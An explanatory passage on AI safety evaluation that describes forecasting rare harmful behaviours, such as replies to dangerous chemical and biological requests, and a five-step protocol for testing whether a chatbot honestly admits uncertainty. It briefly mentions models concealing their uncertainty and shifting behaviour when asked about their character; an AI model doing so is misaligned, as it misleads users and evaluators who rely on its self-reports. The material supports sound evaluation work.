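Repeating a prompt many times can help with rare behaviour, because it may reveal a small risk that a single reply would miss. If a prompt triggers the behaviour once in 200 replies, one reply will almost always look safe. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen with many more prompts:

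1. They estimate the probability *p* that each test prompt triggers the behaviour, either from repeated replies or from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words.
2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is among the test prompts.
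4. They extend the line to estimate the highest probability to expect among, say, 90,000 prompts.

The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide whether a risk deserves attention, but not to promise that it is negligible. The method also assumes that the test prompts resemble those people will use, and the fitted line depends on only ten of the test prompts.

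Evaluators can also train a model to generate realistic examples of the rare behaviour, so that they can study when it occurs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) found that no earlier training method beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by brute force and then trains the model on them. Evaluators may therefore still need to sample many replies first.

### Checking whether a model admits uncertainty

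Suppose a company wants to use a chatbot that describes itself with "I admit uncertainty". An evaluator could check the claim in five steps.

1. **Define the behaviour.** A reply counts as admitting uncertainty if it expresses doubt about the specific answer it gives. A standard warning that AI can make mistakes doesn't count. The evaluator should measure doubt in correct answers as well as wrong ones, because a model that doubts everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
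2. **Sample varied situations.** The evaluator collects, for example, 400 factual questions from the company's own users or from public conversations. Each one starts a new conversation, with the system prompt, tools and reasoning setting that the company will use. The conversation shouldn't include any questions about the model's character, because these can change its behaviour, as Kocielnik and colleagues found.
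3. **Get ratings that people have checked.** Someone looks up the correct answers in independent sources, since an AI judge may share the model's mistakes. Two people then rate a random sample of replies for doubt without knowing which answers are correct. If they agree well with each other and with AI judges from several companies, the judges can rate the rest. Sheahan and Carroll's results suggest caution here, because predictions of how often models conceal uncertainty were about three times less accurate when the judge couldn't see the model's reasoning.
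4. **Report intervals.** Suppose the model gets 120 questions wrong and expresses doubt in 78 of those answers. That is 65 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 56 to 74. If it also expresses doubt in 42 of its 280 correct answers, or 15 percent, the interval is about 11 to 19. The model's doubts are therefore informative, but it still gives about a third of its wrong answers without any warning. Even if it had expressed doubt in all 120 wrong answers, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to 2.5 percent.
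5. **Limit the claim to what was tested.** The report should give the model's version, the date, the system prompt, the settings and the kind of questions. After an update, the evaluator should run the test again. With about 120 wrong answers each time and new questions in the second test, the change would have to be about 17 percentage points for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Reusing the same questions usually makes smaller changes detectable, as long as the developer hasn't trained the new version on them.
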